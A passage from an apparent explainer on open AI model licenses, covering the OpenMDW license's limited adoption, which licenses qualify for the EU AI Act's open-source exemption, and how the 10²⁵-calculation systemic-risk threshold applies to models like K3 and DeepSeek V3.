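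The other publishers include Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity language models to OpenMDW, and Poolside, which makes coding models. In August the US Department of Energy chose Arcee as the first industry partner for a program of open scientific models. The department plans to release a model based on Arcee's work, and this would be awkward if Arcee's license restricted who could use that work. But there is no sign that the department chose Arcee because of its license.

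OpenMDW is still little used, with 48 releases. These releases show that one large company and several small ones are willing to give up restrictions, but not that developers in general are doing so.

### The EU's open source exemption

A restrictive license can also bring more paperwork in the European Union. The EU's AI Act imposes four main duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. They must:

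1. keep technical documentation about the model and its training, and give it to regulators on request
2. give information to companies that build the model into their own products
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
4. publish a summary of the training data.

Cooley notes that developers of open source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the others. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

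In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licenses meet this test. A license fails if it limits the model to non-commercial or research use, forbids distribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. A license can still pass if it requires credit or makes people share modified versions on the same terms. The guidelines also allow some narrow, proportionate restrictions meant to protect safety or fundamental rights.

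Most of the restrictive licenses compared earlier would fail under the guidelines. MiniMax's M2.7 is limited to non-commercial use, Llama 4 has a limit on users, and K3 and Qwen3.8-Max require separate agreements for hosting. The guidelines mention thresholds for users, not revenue, but a revenue limit like Devstral 2's excludes large companies in much the same way. Lists of forbidden uses are harder to judge. A ban on child abuse images would probably be acceptable, while a ban on all military or medical use might be too broad.

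The guidelines don't bind the courts and the Commission can revise them, so a developer should check the current version before choosing a license.

Losing the exemption isn't very expensive for a company that can afford to train a large model. Moonshot published a technical report with K3 anyway, and much of that material could go into the documentation. The duties carry some risk, since the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties are a heavier burden for a small developer with no lawyers in Europe.

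For the largest models, the license makes no difference, because the Act excludes models with "systemic risk" from the exemption. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the line at about 16 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for its much smaller V3, so K3 is probably over the limit, and Moonshot would gain nothing under this exemption by switching to the MIT License. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the limit. For a model of that size, the choice of license can decide whether the developer gets the exemption.
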